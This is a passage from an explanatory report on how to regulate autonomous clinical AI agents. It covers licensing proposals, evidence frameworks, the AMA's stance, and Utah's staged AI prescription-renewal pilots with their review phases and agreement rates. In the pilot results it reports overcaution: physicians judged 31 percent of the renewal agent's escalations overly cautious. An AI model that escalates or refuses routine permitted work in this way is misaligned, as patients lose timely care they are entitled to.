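Rittenberg and colleagues think some central regulation would still be necessary, because someone has to assess a model's potential for harm before deployment. They also doubt that medical boards could easily acquire the expertise. A coalition warns in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) that disciplinary review suffers without reliable audit trails and preserved decision logs. The coalition also objects to marketing that equates software with licensed clinicians, and an official licence would make such marketing easier.

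Some legislative proposals would move faster than the academic ones. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model state bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider, with state-funded payment and expedited ethical review for trials. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license informational and autonomous services separately and sort them by the risk of the condition. It also declares that states must not use regulation to protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Bressman has urged states experimenting with licences to set clear standards and not let developers dictate the terms.

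### PHTI's evidence requirements

A licensing board would still have to decide what level of performance to require. Participants in PHTI's workshop felt strongly that agents should be compared with the care that local patients receive today. They said that about half of patients get care that follows guidelines. Only one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control. Under that standard, a renewal agent that got blood pressure under control in 35 percent of patients would pass in a clinic that now does so in 25 percent and fail in one that does so in 45 percent.

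The participants wanted requirements to rise with clinical risk. An assistive tool might need only a retrospective review of whether its advice was appropriate, while a tool that starts treatment independently might need prospective monitoring and an explicit safety floor. They preferred measuring outcomes, such as the time it takes to control a patient's blood pressure, to measuring process. They also wanted tests of the whole workflow, including the people who oversee it.

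They disagreed about how much evidence to require and whether to start with low-risk patients, who are safer to treat but have less to gain. PHTI expects that academic hospitals may ask for proof that an agent is no worse than existing care, while poorer health systems may accept less evidence where the alternatives are demonstrably worse. Accepting less is reasonable for a patient who would otherwise get no treatment, but it could leave the poorest patients with the least tested agents for years unless someone sets a minimum standard that applies everywhere.

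The participants agreed that regulation must change before agents can have more autonomy. The changes they listed were rules for delegating prescribing authority to software, standards for documenting its decisions, payment for work done by AI alone, and solutions to obstacles in liability and licensing law. They thought developers may have to accept liability for what their systems do autonomously.

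The workshop also discussed "principles-based validation". A regulator or purchaser would define a principle such as "safe medication adjustment" and set the evidence required for each level of autonomy. Once a company had validated its dosing logic against the principle, later products with the same logic would only have to show that they conform, and the company could update the underlying model without a full resubmission. This could work well for a fixed dosing algorithm. But if a language model chooses the dose, replacing the model may change the logic, in which case the earlier validation would no longer cover it.

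### Tying authority to validated tasks

Safavi-Naini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that validating an agent in one clinical situation provides minimal evidence about its performance in another. Their Skill-Mix framework describes a situation by condition, phase of care, setting, task and professional role. Three further dimensions describe the agent's part in it: whom the agent serves, where in the reasoning it contributes, and what authority it is assigned. A choice on each of the eight dimensions defines a "cell", and every claim of competence has to specify one.

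An agent's assigned authority can be monitoring, augmentation or automation. In monitoring, the agent observes people's reasoning and gives feedback without directly influencing the current decision. In augmentation, a person makes the decision and uses the agent's output as one input. In automation, the agent replaces human work at that point and people verify the result afterwards. Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn that a screen's design can shift authority in practice, whatever the formal label.

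Skill-Mix lists 1,918 conditions, 7 phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 roles, which combine into about 804 million clinical situations. With 84 ways of involving an agent, there are roughly 67.5 billion combinations, or cells, although many make no clinical sense. Increasing doses would count as a new task for the renewal agent, but none of the eight dimensions records a patient's age, so a clinic could extend the agent from adults under 65 to 80-year-olds without leaving the cell. A hospital that adopted Skill-Mix would therefore need to add patient characteristics.

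Nobody can test billions of cells, so it matters how far a result in one cell applies to neighbouring ones. Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite a review of radiology models in which fewer than 6 percent kept their original performance on outside data. The average fall in the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it, was 8 percent. That is a real loss, but it also implies that the models kept most of their performance on average. "Minimal evidence" therefore seems too strong for the same task at a new hospital. It may be right for a new task or a higher level of authority, to which the review does not apply. The framework has not yet been tested prospectively on actual clinical systems, and clinicians, patients, regulators and institutions would have to agree on the pass mark for each cell.

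### Authority in a chain of agents

Skill-Mix is most helpful where one agent passes work to another. In Safavi-Naini and colleagues' example, a patient with a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, wears a recording patch. One agent automatically collects and condenses the signal, and a second proposes an urgency category for a clinician to consider. The system also asks the patient about symptoms and dispatches an ambulance once the clinician confirms. The service spans at least seven cells. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that authority "does not compose predictably" in such chains, because a clinician who treats the first agent as an adviser may not know that a later one acts automatically.

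Suppose a clinic splits its renewal agent in two. Agent A reads the record and summarises the patient's drugs, kidney tests and blood pressure. The clinic validated A under augmentation, with a physician comparing each summary with the record. Four percent of the summaries contained a serious error, and physicians caught three-quarters of those, so 1 percent of summaries still contained a serious error after review. Agent B uses a summary to decide whether to renew or refer. The clinic validated B under automation, but on summaries that experts had already corrected, and B decided wrongly in 1 percent of cases. Someone who added the two error rates would expect about 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients.

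When the clinic connects the agents, no physician reads A's summaries before B acts on them, so all 40 faulty summaries per 1,000 reach B. If B decides wrongly on all 40, the chain makes about 50 wrong decisions per 1,000, because B also errs on 1 percent of the other 960. If B recognises half of the faulty summaries and refers those patients, the total is about 30. The clinic cannot predict the total from its existing results because it never tested B on a faulty summary.

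Safavi-Naini and colleagues suggest that a chain should have no more authority than its most restricted cell, unless someone explicitly governs the behaviour of the whole. Under that rule a physician would again approve each renewal, and would need to see the record as well as A's summary to avoid repeating A's mistake. The rule is too loose for some chains, because two agents that had each qualified for automation would pass even if B had never received A's output. It can also be too strict. The heart-patch service includes some monitoring authority, so the rule, read literally, would prevent the whole chain from directly influencing a decision. Most useful chains would probably need the exception for explicit governance, and the obvious way to justify it is to test the chain as one system.

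### When defensible steps add up to harm

Under both licensing and Skill-Mix, an agent's authority depends on its results across many patients. Liu and Liu would also make it depend on what has already happened to the individual patient. They focus on agents that manage care over weeks or months, whose earlier actions affect the situations they face later.

Their main example is a patient on warfarin, an anticlotting drug that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. Following an approved protocol, the agent postpones the test, continues the dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range, and closes the outreach task. Each step may be defensible. But if closing the task removed the only reminder, and nobody is responsible for the postponed test, the patient may keep taking warfarin without blood tests.

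Liu and Liu distinguish reversibility, whether someone can undo an action, from recoverability, whether people can still steer the patient's care back to an acceptable course. Care can stay recoverable after an irreversible treatment if monitoring and other options remain. Closing a reminder is easy to undo, but if nobody notices it was closed, the chance to correct the patient's care can be lost. Recoverability is a better guide to how much authority an agent should have than Zheng and colleagues' division of actions into reversible and irreversible.

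The remaining opportunity for correction, or "recovery margin", has at least three parts. Biological reserve is whether the patient's body still allows effective treatment. Operational reserve is whether staff can reach, test and treat the patient in time. Epistemic reserve is whether they have enough reliable information to recognise the problem and respond. Liu and Liu say a good value in one part should not offset a critical deficit in another. They also treat a missing blood test as uncertainty, not as evidence that the patient is well.

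To protect this margin, a ledger outside the agent's control would record every outstanding duty with a deadline and a responsible person. Suppose the warfarin test must happen by day 10 and the clinic sets a three-day buffer. If nobody has confirmed a test by day 7, separate supervisory software blocks the agent from postponing again or changing the dose. The agent may still contact the patient and keep records. A human takeover counts only when a clinician has reconstructed what happened and accepted responsibility, so acknowledging an alert is not enough. The agent regains authority only if a person grants it again for a defined scope and duration.

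An agent with an excellent record could therefore lose authority over one patient and keep it for thousands of others. Neither a licence nor a validated cell provides for this. The proposal also complicates PHTI's local comparison. Where laboratories and urgent care are hard to reach, PHTI's participants would accept weaker evidence because patients have few alternatives, but Liu and Liu point out that patients there are also harder to rescue if the same action goes wrong. They ask health systems to strengthen rescue arrangements where they can, and don't conclude that poor areas should go without agents, since restricting an agent can also cause harm.

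Nobody has yet validated recovery margin as a clinical measure. Liu and Liu set two tests for their idea. The first is whether poor recovery margins predict missed escalations and difficult takeovers better than the patient's severity and the agent's task performance do. The second is whether their controls reduce those failures more than established safeguards do, without an unacceptable increase in needless escalation or workload. To test takeovers, they would interrupt agents both at random and near the point where authority should narrow, and measure how quickly and how well a clinician picks up the case. They expect limited benefit for bounded tasks that end in a clinician's review, such as a simple renewal under advance review.

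### The implantable defibrillator

Medicine already accepts the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, which monitors the heart's rhythm and automatically treats dangerous rhythms that meet programmed criteria. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, attributes this acceptance to the limits placed on the device. Clinicians can program its detection zones, it delivers treatment in tiers, and staff can override it and review its record of what it did. According to Modi, clinicians never required it to detect abnormal rhythms with certainty.

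The defibrillator is a good example of authority that people grant, monitor and revise for each patient. A cardiologist can read the record and change the programmed limits without altering the device's design. The defibrillator is weaker evidence for letting a language-model agent act alone. It chooses from a few treatments based on a heart signal, while a renewal agent interprets free text and may encounter situations that nobody listed. A dangerous heart rhythm can also kill before a clinician could approve a shock, whereas a blood-pressure renewal can usually wait a few hours. Another difference, which Modi mentions, is that many clinical AI systems enter use after retrospective studies and staged evaluations instead of randomised trials of patient outcomes.

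### The case for a permanent physician role

The American Medical Association (AMA) would not let an agent replace a physician's judgement on the basis of its measured performance. In June 2026, its House of Delegates told the association to seek laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", as quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The American College of Physicians also wants to limit AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions.

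One of the AMA's reasons is that medicine is more than the tasks on which researchers compare doctors and software. In its August framework, the AMA treats human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology as lasting responsibilities, even as the tasks change. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he doubted anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also questioned whether merely performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. The AMA is also concerned about transparency, bias, explainability and the long-term effects on physicians and patients.

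Better evidence could ease the worry about bias, but it could hardly settle whether a patient is owed a human who takes responsibility. The AMA's position on that question does not depend on error rates. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more limited version, which would require human intervention when a decision crosses a preset threshold, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. It would also record who intervened, so that someone is accountable.

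Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues published the most direct reply, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, in August 2026. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease, and that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a person who steps in to correct it is likely to make the results worse. Their argument would still require a clinic to show first that its agent is consistently better at the task in question. They also concede, according to epocrates, that payment, regulation and liability still assume a clinician.

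Both sides have a financial interest. The AMA represents physicians, and the article's authors include Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026). Supporters of licensing are also divided. Wachter, who wrote the JAMA licensing proposal with Emanuel and Bergman, expects physicians aided by AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

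In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that many of the studies behind such claims measure steps in care, often with simulated patients, rather than whether patients do better. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. This result is a good reason to require evidence of better patient outcomes before granting autonomy, but it does not show that AI alone would have done worse, because clinicians made the decisions in that trial.

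In *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), doctors raise a different objection to permanent oversight, arguing that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a dependable failsafe. They describe a case in which an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it takes time to justify and could harm the patient if the software is right.

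Bergman argues, in response to the AMA, that if every decision needs a clinician, AI can extend the work of existing clinicians but cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. This argument is strong where patients would otherwise go untreated, but weak where a physician is available and the check takes a minute.

The two sides may disagree less about routine care than it seems. A defibrillator works at a cardiologist's direction, although nobody approves each shock. Similarly, if a physician sets a renewal agent's limits for a particular patient and reviews them regularly, the agent could arguably renew lisinopril "at the direction of the treating physician" without the physician signing each renewal. The AMA might reject that reading, but it is consistent with the quoted words.

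## Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Utah has put into practice much of what the licensing proposals describe. Since January 2026 its residents have been able to ask an AI agent to renew a prescription, and in October another company's agent began diagnosing acne and choosing the treatment. Each agent starts under advance review and can gain independence in stages. The state publishes its agreements with the companies, so anyone can compare the promised stages with what the companies and regulators have done since.

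### Suspending enforcement of the rules

The pilots' legal basis is a regulatory mitigation agreement between a company, the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field. Under the Utah Code, the agreement lets the company deploy AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it, while that law or rule still applies to everyone else. The parties can agree on lower fines, time to correct a breach before penalties apply, or other terms suited to the case.

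In October 2025, Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing that allows its software to authorise prescription renewals. The company started renewing prescriptions the following January. The division, which licenses the state's health professionals, promises not to act against the company for conduct that would normally be unlawful without a licence. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a patient's medical records and make them available.

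Every prescription still carries a doctor's name. A source quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said that a Doctronic physician will be the listed prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI decides by itself. The division has promised not to discipline that physician for unprofessional conduct just for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician has no direct dealings with the patient or another provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". The wording of the standards is the same, but the division, which enforces them, has agreed to limit its enforcement when the AI acts alone.

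These promises last only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement and renews drugs on an approved list. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. This kind of authority is probably much easier to withdraw than a licence, because the office can end the agreement at will and Doctronic has no right it could defend at a hearing.

### What Doctronic's agent may do

A patient who wants a renewal creates a free account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise, it asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and compares the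 answers with clinical guidelines.

If the renewal looks appropriate, the agent can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug. It cannot start a drug or change a treatment plan. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic describes the software as a multi-agent system, but the agreement grants authority to the system as a whole.

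The signed list has 192 drugs, including lisinopril and amlodipine, the two drugs in the running example of a blood-pressure agent. It also covers metformin for diabetes, statins, thyroid tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. Clinicians from outside the company reviewed the list before launch and had several riskier drugs removed.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the list, because Doctronic's agent may renew metformin, statins and some blood-pressure drugs for which, according to the same memo, kidney or liver tests matter. The kidney tests apply to metformin and the blood-pressure drugs, and the liver tests to statins.

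### Three phases and their criteria

Under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision in advance for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. After that, they do monthly spot checks, analyse escalated cases every quarter and review clinical outcomes once a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10 percent sample, which would be a far weaker check than the agreement requires.

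Sources also differ on the first phase. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's summary, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement sets a single total for all 192 drugs. Under the agreement, the agent could have stopped needing advance review after 250 patients on statins and blood-pressure tablets, and then acted alone on a blood thinner it had rarely handled.

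The state has since adopted the stricter rule. According to the FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move to phase 2. The FAQ does not define the groups. If they match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase 2.

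Even then, 250 lisinopril renewals could be enough to advance the rest of the cardiovascular class. That class originally included flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that the state later removed as too risky. The new rule also counts prescriptions, while the signed agreement counts patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

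Besides reaching 250, the agent is supposed to do well on a set of benchmarks, though the agreement gives no figure for any of them. The phase 1 benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed.

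The FAQ explains that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before its oversight is relaxed, and that the state publishes its agreement with each company so that the public can see the standard. For Doctronic, the public can see what the company must measure but not the scores it must reach. The benchmarks also don't measure patients' health, although the company must report any adverse outcome it learns about.

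### The first five months of results

At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. The figure appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that Doctronic's founders co-wrote and that the company cited in its proposal to the state. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of the visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. The study did not test renewals, so it is weak evidence on whether the agent would detect that a patient on lisinopril is overdue for a kidney test.

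The state's figures concern real renewals. After about three months of use, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its agent and the physicians disagreed as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system fail had found some weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users.

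Utah released five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, shown here with counts for a hypothetical 1,000 requests. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, or 720, and escalated the other 280 for reasons such as overdue laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, about 655, and wanted more information before approving the other 65. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent, about 87, overly cautious. Overall, they agreed with about 85 percent of the agent's decisions, and more than half of their disagreements were about excessive caution.

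Fierce Healthcare also reports that the agreement rate rises from 91 to 97 percent if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two physicians approves it. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information before approving the renewal, and usually thought the agent had gathered enough. Second physicians apparently did not review renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate.

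The gap between 91 and 97 percent would matter more once the agent acts alone. If it kept making the same decisions, then in about 65 of every 1,000 requests it would renew a prescription that the first physician would have held back, including about 22 that both physicians would have held back. Judging by Doctronic's risk ratings, many of these renewals would probably do no harm, but some patients would get another three months of tablets when they should have had a blood test first.

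The figures the state has published come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The office has since started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, summarises the early data as showing that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This may be a fair description, but how much it shows about the agent depends on how good the reviewers' judgment is.

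Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, physicians held back about 16 renewals, too few to show how the agent handles any particular drug.

About seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. The office's current FAQ describes the new route to phase 2 but doesn't list any medication group that has used it.

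The company would like the agent to approve more. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" in response to the overcautious escalations. The office is less eager for this change and, in its data sheet, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic retunes the agent, the earlier agreement rate will describe a more cautious version than the one being considered for independent operation, and physicians would need to review new cases to check whether the extra approvals are sound.

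The pilot has produced much less evidence of benefit. The office said on its status page that it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once it knew more about safety. In the meantime it had only anecdotes, such as accounts of patients who valued a service that works at any hour and in several languages.

### The medical board and other critics

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

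The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it may issue such letters only from a public meeting. They also invited it to examine the agreement rates and escalation figures as they came in.

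This addressed the immediate safety concern well but the board's larger objection poorly. A physician's signature on each renewal makes phase 1 reasonably safe however well the agent performs, but the pilot is meant to find out whether that signature can be removed. According to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), the board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on 21 May and voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office. Two public members who had not signed the original letter explained why.

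Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, was more favourable to the pilot. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, she wrote that the pilot had meaningful safeguards, such as physician review of the early cases and automatic escalation of complex ones. A summary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute also lists the contractual ban on using patients' data for other purposes.

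But TechTarget reports that Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after customers have accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

The documents give some support to both concerns. Drug Topics' source said in April that Doctronic had acknowledged liability for problems its AI causes. But the office found a clause in the company's public terms of service under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

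The agreement lets the director of the AI office amend Doctronic's plan, including its scope, in writing after consulting the licensing division. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs, including GLP-1 drugs, if the system proves safe. Mello's worry would be most justified if the state approved injectables based on results from tablets.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the agent is safe to use independently. It asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there was clear, independently validated evidence of safety. It also wants the evaluation to check whether the agent misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, had objected in May to treating renewals as low-risk administration.

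### What the state changed

Two weeks after refusing the suspension, the office published its memo proposing new conditions. Most of it deals with patient records. Surescripts can show the agent that a patient has been collecting lisinopril, but not that the patient's kidney function has fallen or that a doctor decided last month to stop the drug. The office considered requiring access to the patient's electronic record, or else a free telehealth appointment, before any renewal. It decided to require only that Doctronic recommend one or the other and record the reason if the patient declines.

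The office reasoned that a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot is most likely to help, since by one estimate more than a fifth of Utah's adults have no primary-care provider. It also argued that ordinary care is less well informed than it sounds, because clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The office conceded in its memo that these comparisons are imperfect, because a patient's record over time is most useful in chronic disease, and the pharmacist can at least talk to the patient.

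The office also argued that compulsory access to records would add little safety, partly because a physician already reviews every renewal before it goes out. This is true only in phase 1, so the state should arguably reconsider the records rule for each medication group that moves to phase 2.

The memo proposed stronger measures for the riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs from the list. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all make bleeding more likely, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician review twice a year after that.

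The memo's plan for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can upset the body's salt balance, requires a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter. The agent could never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

These conditions narrow the agent's authority drug by drug, which is more precise than moving the whole pilot up or down a phase. They also weaken the memo's earlier claim that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which full records matter most.

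The state has confirmed fewer changes. The FAQ lists the new rule for medication groups and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. The state's slides also mention updated liability terms, better use of records and clearer procedures for certain drugs, but they don't specify how closely these follow the memo. The FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure against that liability or cover it themselves.

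The board's AI working group now meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals and suggest safeguards before approval. Fierce Healthcare quotes Zach Boyd, the office's director, as wanting no "sense that there's any kind of infighting". Mello also appears on the slides as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group. The same slides include a request for the board's help with about 40 new proposals, which is a lot of work for physicians and other members who also discipline human practitioners.

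The other main addition is outside evaluators, with whom the Utah Department of Commerce announced a partnership when it added new pilots to the programme. According to the FAQ, evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals, and auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and test the safeguards on pilots such as Nolla's. Outside evaluation directly addresses the weakness in Doctronic's early data, but the office has not yet published any evaluator's findings.

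### Legion, Nolla and the newer pilots

The later agreements follow Doctronic's pattern but contain more numbers. The figures for Legion Health, a psychiatric company, come from a page of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Those for Nolla Health come from the office's FAQ and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
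|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Advance review | 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients, two physicians |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, checked weekly |
| Monthly spot check | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
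| Agreement rate needed to leave advance review | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98% | At least 95% |
| Agreement rate needed to leave retrospective review | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 99% | No figure in the FAQ |

Legion's strict thresholds limit physician disagreement to 4 of the first 250 decisions (1.6%) and 9 of the next 1,000 (0.9%). A stricter limit makes sense once review becomes retrospective. Legion's agent renews only maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, and must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. It may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

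Doctronic's 91 percent agreement would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests, while its 97 percent would pass Nolla's and fail Legion's. An advancement criterion therefore has to specify whose agreement counts and what happens when two physicians disagree, as well as the percentage. Because the tasks differ, these results do not show that Doctronic's agent is worse.

Nolla's agent treats a much milder problem but has broader clinical authority because, unlike the renewal agents, it can start a treatment that no clinician has previously chosen. Since 5 October, Utah adults have been able to photograph their face, answer questions about their health, and receive a diagnosis and a prescription for one of eight topical treatments. The agent may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or escalate cases involving severe acne, pregnancy and several other conditions.

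Press accounts differ slightly on the size of the second stage. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that about 500 patients would follow the first 100. HealthDay and Cybernews (*AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*) put the second stage at 400, for a total of 500.

The FAQ confirms the criterion of 95 percent agreement between the physicians and the AI. It also requires that the agent has not missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should always halt it, and that the company then applies to advance. The hard-stop requirement is a useful addition because an agent could agree with physicians 99 times in 100 and still give a pregnant patient the wrong cream.

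The FAQ does not list the absence of serious adverse events as a separate criterion for advancing. It requires the results to hold "across hundreds of cases", which is puzzling because the first stage covers 100 patients. It also gives no method for calculating agreement when two physicians review the same prescription. If approval by either physician counted as agreement, the rule would be as lenient as the one used to calculate Doctronic's 97 percent.

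Nolla is more confident. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, the company says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96 percent of cases in internal tests. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, which was "just a chance to do it live". The state has not endorsed either figure. A live pilot is also a harder test than an internal one because patients may submit poor photographs or forget to mention a pregnancy.

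John Whyte of the AMA doubted that AI tools practising medicine on their own could meet the standards that apply to humans. But Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Birth control would be a much bigger step than lowering the age limit, because the agent would be choosing systemic drugs for a different purpose.

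The state has also approved August AI, which would renew medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would provide virtual pelvic-floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Expect Fitness's agent can assess patients, screen symptoms and deliver conservative exercises, but it does not prescribe drugs. Its pilot will therefore test whether the same staged approach works for treatment given over many sessions.

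### Losing authority

Utah's advancement criteria have become more precise with each agreement, but its withdrawal triggers still depend mostly on discretion. The clearest triggers apply to Nolla and Expect Fitness. According to the FAQ, these companies must notify regulators within 24 hours of any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach. That notice pauses the agent's independent work, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

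This trigger works well for a single dramatic failure, because people can usually tell whether it has happened and the consequence follows at once. A gradual decline is harder to catch. The office explains that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", which prevents an agent from gaining authority but does not take any away. If physicians' agreement with Nolla's agent fell from 97 to 90 percent during the monthly spot checks, they would have to review each disagreement immediately, but the FAQ sets no rate at which the agent would return to advance review. It also sets no standard for regaining independence after a pause.

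Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic trigger. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. Without published figures for those benchmarks, outsiders cannot tell when the pilot should be modified or cancelled.

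So far, Utah has narrowed Doctronic's authority because clinicians objected to particular drugs, before anyone had reported serious harm and without waiting for a measured result to cross a threshold. This was sensible for flecainide, because a trigger based on results would have acted only after some patients had received bad renewals. But it worked because the drug's dangers were already well known. Clinicians are less likely to anticipate a fault specific to the software, such as misreading one brand's labels, so the state would need a measured trigger to catch such faults.

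Doctronic's agent will also lose its authority to renew prescriptions if its term expires without an extension, however often physicians have agreed with it. The initial term runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and the pilot was live for only about nine of those months. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ allows two, and the office must decide on each.

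## How much evidence a change of authority needs

Utah lets one company's agent leave advance review after 100 patients with at least 95 percent agreement, and another's after 250 requests with above 98 percent agreement. Whether these samples are large enough depends on the error rate they are meant to rule out. A hundred cases can expose an agent that is wrong one time in five, but they provide very little evidence about an error that harms one patient in a thousand. A clinic can do most of this calculation before it signs anything.

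### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose the renewal agent causes serious harm in a proportion p of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no serious harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate of harm that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

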